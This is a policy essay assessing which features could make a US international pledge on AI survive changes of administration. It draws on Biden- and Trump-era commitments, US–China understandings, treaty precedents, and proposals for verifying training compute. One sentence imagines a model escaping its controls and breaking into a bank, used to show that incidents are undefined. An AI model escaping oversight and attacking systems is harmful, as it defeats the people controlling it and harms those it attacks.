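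## Which of these features a US pledge on AI could have

Laplace's rule gives a new commitment an even chance of surviving its first change of party, because it has no record to count. But the United States already has a short record on AI. Joe Biden's administration made promises about AI in several legal forms, and Donald Trump inherited them all in January 2025.

### What happened to Biden's promises

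Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a domestic measure, but it gave his diplomacy on AI some substance. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test advanced models, but in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission towards helping American industry.

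The United States also launched a declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for armed forces to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". An early version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. By later that year, 47 countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but Just Security reported that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. The work could end without anyone renouncing the declaration.

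A related series of summits on military AI has also lost American support. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign the declaration at the third summit, in Spain, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that 40 countries had endorsed it by the end of that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 declaration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that countries unsure of their relations with the United States hesitate to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

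The only binding treaty among these promises is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Because the convention is not yet in force, a president who disliked it could withdraw only the US signature.

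### Human control of nuclear weapons

Of Biden's promises on AI, his last has held up best. In November 2024 he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political commitment, which Trump could have disowned. But Congress put a similar idea into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed that December. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the Biden–Xi statement.

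The FY2025 NDAA's wording on AI and nuclear weapons is weaker than some descriptions of it. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents it as keeping final authorisation firmly under human control. The text in AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence* declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section sets no penalty and withholds no money. It also describes AI favourably as a way to strengthen early-warning networks, so the policy would still allow a president to make that decision within minutes based on a machine's alarm.

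S. 4784, a 2026 Senate bill, would go further and ban using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What Trump and Xi wrote down

Trump has reached his own understandings on AI with Xi. After their Washington summit in September 2026, each government published a list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House listed the same two items. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",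 Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued these steps because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. But neither list defines an incident. If an American company's model escaped its controls and broke into a Chinese bank, it is unclear who would have to call whom, or how soon.

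In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they limit neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the same interview, he also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose its own targets during a battle already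 under way would break the broader version but not the narrower one.

Neither version appears in China's official account, which had one line on AI, calling for closer communication, protection against security risks and keeping the technology "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, and called the military understanding the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

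| Promise | Made | Legal form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI safety | October 2023 | Domestic order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Declaration on military AI | February 2023 | Political commitment | Meetings stopped in 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed September 2024 | Treaty | Unratified by the United States and not in force |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | Political commitment | China repeated a broader version in 2026 |
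| Nuclear AI policy in the defense act | December 2024 | Statute stating a policy | Enacted, with no penalty or spending ban |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political commitment | Agreed in writing, with no definition of an incident |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | November 2026 | Spoken account of an understanding | Unexplained by either government |

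The idea of human control has survived one change of party, but the meetings meant to support it have not. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but two years later Trump's officials had to negotiate a new dialogue. A president can easily repeat a phrase, as with the nuclear umbrella, but a working group needs staff and someone who wants it to continue.

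### Worried voters in both parties

Many Americans in both parties are uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. A Gallup survey that spring found that roughly eight in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Both surveys are old for a subject that changes this quickly, and neither included a question about a pledge to other countries.

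Pew also found that a little over half of Republicans, but only slightly more than a third of Democrats, trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. Trump was president at the time. If trust depends on who holds the White House, voters who favor AI rules may still oppose a pledge made by the other party's president.

The best evidence from Congress is a July 2025 vote in which the Senate removed, by 99-1, a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Some Republicans had backed the provision, but Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington State Democrat, led the effort to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision's main champion, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Still, Republicans had blocked something that their own party's leaders wanted. The vote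 did not settle the issue, because that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Several AI bills have had sponsors from both parties. In 2023 three Democrats and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, proposed to forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme before release.

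The most ambitious proposal is a bill from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Democrats will control both chambers, so such a ban is more likely to get a hearing, but a law that only one party supports would start with the same weakness as the Paris Agreement.

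Trump's own position on AI limits has varied. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the talks were going on while he publicly rejected such limits. At the summit Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. These remarks leave Republican legislators without a settled party line, which gives them some freedom but makes it risky to sponsor anything binding.

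The NATO commitment is supported by people who would lose something if it ended, such as military officers, host communities, and legislators who have built careers on it. Voters worried about AI are not yet organised in that way. A president who abandoned an AI pledge would disappoint many people but would not take anything concrete from them.

### Who would gain from a pledge

DuPont and Honeywell had other refrigerants to sell once the old ones became illegal, but no AI company has a comparable substitute. A supermarket that gives up HFCs can still keep its food cold, while a company that agrees not to train a more powerful model can offer only a less powerful one. Tools for testing models and monitoring their use can make AI safer, but nobody has shown that they let a company build the most powerful systems without serious risk.

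Some companies could still benefit from rules that bind their competitors. A developer that already pays for safety testing is at a cost disadvantage to one that does not, and would prefer both to pay. DeSombre explains American support for the Montreal Protocol in this way. The gap in safety testing between AI developers could be wide. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report published by the developer. She adds that this is changing. Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations, and a founder of Zhipu has called for international cooperation on AI systems that improve themselves.

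Companies that sell testing, security or monitoring equipment would gain more directly, as would makers of chips whose past use an inspector could verify. These businesses are small compared with those that would lose from a limit on training. Chip makers would sell fewer processors, data centre builders would have less work, and investors who have paid for growth would object. Smaller developers would complain that the rules protected the leaders, and they might be right, because testing costs would take up a larger share of their revenue.

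The AI industry's disagreement over regulation has already reached elections. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation and began with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Companies would be divided over an AI pledge from the start, so it could not count on the united lobbying that helped win approval for the Kigali Amendment.

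### Sixty-seven votes and a limit that ages

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 of them. If Democrats held 51 seats and voted together, they would still need 16 of the 49 Republicans, or about a third. The Kigali Amendment won more Republicans than that, but it had the backing of a statute and an industry. A narrow treaty on nuclear launch decisions might reach 67 votes if a Republican president submitted it. A treaty to limit AI training probably would not, and a president would have to negotiate one before the Senate could vote on it.

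Technical change is another reason to hesitate over a permanent treaty. The most obvious thing to limit is the number of operations used in training, which Biden's order used as its threshold, because it can be roughly measured and more training has usually produced more capable models. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

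If that rate continued, the computation needed would halve every eight months and fall to 1/64 of the original amount after four years. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would then permit a model that would have needed 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations when the treaty was signed. Negotiators could not know how fast their limit would weaken, because the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from five to fourteen months, which over four years gives a factor of anywhere from about 11 to nearly 800.

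Koremenos expects governments to choose a fixed term when they face this kind of uncertainty. A term of two or three years would require them to reset the number. Renewing the provision through the annual defense act could be less risky than passing it alone, since Congress had agreed on a defense act for 64 consecutive years by 2024, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*.

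The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits by vote, without new ratification. An AI agreement with many members could copy this, but in one between only the United States and China, any change would need both governments to agree, because neither would let the other outvote it.

Thorbecke doubts that a formal accord is the best place to start. She thinks researchers and companies in the two countries could share information about dangerous models without a treaty, because each side has its own reasons to want control. This sharing could begin sooner than a formal accord, but it would leave little for a later president to inherit.

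### What could build up around a pledge

An international pledge on AI could draw on work the US government already does or is required to do. The Commerce Department's testing centre employs people who know how to evaluate advanced models, and officials license exports of advanced chips. The defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and provides for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

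They also sit inside the executive branch, where PEPFAR's staff and contracts proved vulnerable. Congress can require a committee to exist, but a president who dislikes it can leave posts empty or appoint people who rarely meet. The hardest parts to remove would be those that others own or control, such as an international inspectorate, a laboratory that several governments pay for, or monitoring equipment that companies have built into their data centres.

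Inspection would take the longest to set up. When the Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA was already 13 years old. AI has no such agency, and inspectors would also need an agreed quantity to measure. The parties to the Kigali Amendment count HFCs by weight and warming effect. For AI, the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and the tests that measure ability directly go out of date or give results that vary with how the tester prompts the model.

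Checking a count of operations would be difficult too. Large data centres are easy to see and use a lot of electricity, but from outside they look much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to distinguish the two uses. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would then check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips to train a forbidden model.

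Inspection could work only if manufacturers built the necessary features into chips before most of them were sold, and companies would want proof that inspectors could not steal their models. Inspectors would also be unlikely to find a finished model copied onto a few disks. A serious system would probably take years to build, and a new president might take office before it was finished.

### Three sample pledges

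The ratings below use the same features as the comparison of older commitments. They describe which features each pledge could plausibly have by January 2029, and they rely more on guesswork than the earlier ratings did.

| Pledge | Support in both parties | Benefit to US industry | Treaty form | Embedding | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Broad but untested | Slight | Possible | Moderate, through existing command procedures | Nuclear umbrella |
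| Limit training of the most powerful systems | Divided | Mixed, with large losers | Unlikely | Weak | ABM Treaty |
| Give allies access to American AI | Fairly broad | Strong | Unnecessary | Strong if companies build abroad | NATO's bases |

Keeping humans in control of nuclear use is the most likely of the three to survive on paper. The military already has procedures that require people to confirm and carry out a launch order, few politicians would campaign to let a machine do it, and Congress has already endorsed the principle. The pledge would require little change, since the United States would mostly be promising to do what it does now. The climate convention also required little and did not survive, but critics blamed it for higher energy bills, an objection that does not apply here.

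The pledge's weakness is that a person can be technically in control without exercising much judgment. For example, an officer might have six minutes to judge a warning while a screen recommends a response with 98% confidence. Neither government could easily tell whether the other's officers ever disagreed with the screen. The pledge might also come under pressure if another nuclear power automated part of its response and American planners concluded that people were too slow. Other countries have done little to develop the rule. The 2026 review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

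A limit on training would be the most consequential of the three and the least likely to last. It would require the United States to hold back a technology that Trump says it is racing China to develop, much as the ABM Treaty stopped George W. Bush from building the missile defences he wanted. A president who suspected China of cheating, or just wanted to get ahead, would have a strong reason to leave. Notice periods would matter more than usual, because a company might train an important new model in the year that many treaties set between notice and exit.

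The best hope for such a limit would be to pass a domestic statute before ratifying the international agreement, as the United States did with the Kigali Amendment. American developers would then face the limit even if a president withdrew from the agreement, and would want foreign competitors to face it too. But when Congress limited HFCs in 2020, governments had already negotiated the amendment and the leading American manufacturers wanted the law. No government has negotiated a limit on AI training, and American AI companies disagree about regulation.

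If the US ended a promise of access for allies, by contrast, the losers would be easy to identify, because American companies want to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad. Even so, policy has been unstable. In January 2025 Biden's administration issued a rule that gave close allies nearly free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Trump's officials announced its repeal that May, two days before companies had to comply. In July Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI. Both presidents wanted allies to use American technology, but a foreign government that had planned around Biden's rule had to make new plans.

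An access pledge could become embedded quickly if companies built large data centres in allied countries under long contracts. Like military bases, the centres would give the host something to withhold and their owners a reason to lobby for keeping the pledge. They would also create disputes, because the host would have to accept American rules about the centres' customers and would depend on Washington to keep the service running. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne.

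If the United States promised allies or poorer countries a share of the wealth from AI, rather than selling them access to the technology, the pledge would look more like the Multilateral Fund. Congress would have to appropriate the money each year, most of the beneficiaries could not vote in American elections, and companies would have little reason to defend the payments unless the recipients spent them on American products.

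### Nuclear weapons, ozone and pathogens as models

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. The agency they imagined would inspect only systems above a certain level of capability or computing power. The comparison is appealing because building the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which, somewhat like enriched uranium, are physical objects from a few suppliers.

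In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking limits on large training runs need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. That preparation is substantial and includes developing secure ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets, and setting up an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they are willing.

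Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a goal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so limits would be very hard to enforce. They also argue that effective limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single failure could harm everyone. They would rather strengthen the defences that keep AI from doing damage, such as computer security. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, rejects the comparison with weapons for a different reason. A pathogen, unlike a missile, can cross a border without anyone intending it, and rival governments may both want early warning of an outbreak. An incident channel is more useful for that kind of danger than for an arms race.

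Another problem with the Nonproliferation Treaty as a precedent is that it lasted in the United States largely because it restrained other countries and let Americans keep their arsenal. An AI agreement that let the countries now leading in AI keep their most powerful systems and forbade them to everyone else would appeal to Washington for the same reason. Other governments would remember that the nuclear powers have yet to disarm, and China would not accept being one of the restricted countries.

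A US pledge on AI could be enforced through trade restrictions, as the ozone agreement is. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether each country enforces common safety standards. Members could refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export specialised chips to it. The paper models its proposal on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and financial crime, but the effect would resemble Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. If a president let US certification lapse, American companies would lose customers and so have a reason to complain.

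The ban on chip exports would be the easier half to enforce, because no test reveals whether an uncertified model helped to design a product, the way a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs. The ozone treaty also had stronger evidence behind it. By the late 1980s scientists were close to agreeing on what was destroying the ozone, and the EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States would be many times the costs. Experts on AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it, so no agency could produce a cost-benefit estimate that both parties would believe.

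### A lasting pledge could preserve a mistake

A commitment that is hard to leave is also hard to correct, so durability is not always an advantage. Suppose governments limit the computation used to train AI, and researchers later find that the main danger comes from thousands of small systems working together. The limit would restrict useful medical research without addressing that danger. By then, inspectors whose jobs depended on the limit and companies whose competitors it kept small would defend it as strongly as they would a good rule.

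The Montreal Protocol's members made a mistake of this sort when their limits pushed manufacturers towards HFCs, which they did not agree to restrict until 2016. They could correct it because they had kept an organisation that met every year, employed scientists to review the evidence and had a procedure for adding chemicals. A treaty that only listed the original chemicals would have been much less useful, even though it would have lasted just as long.

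An AI pledge could follow that example by pairing permanent institutions with numerical limits that expire. Congress might fund inspectors, require companies to report large training runs and oblige a president to give a year's notice before withdrawing from the pledge, but have the limits lapse every two years unless the parties renewed them. This would protect the people and records needed to write a better rule, but an administration that disliked the limits could let them expire and leave the inspectors with nothing to enforce.
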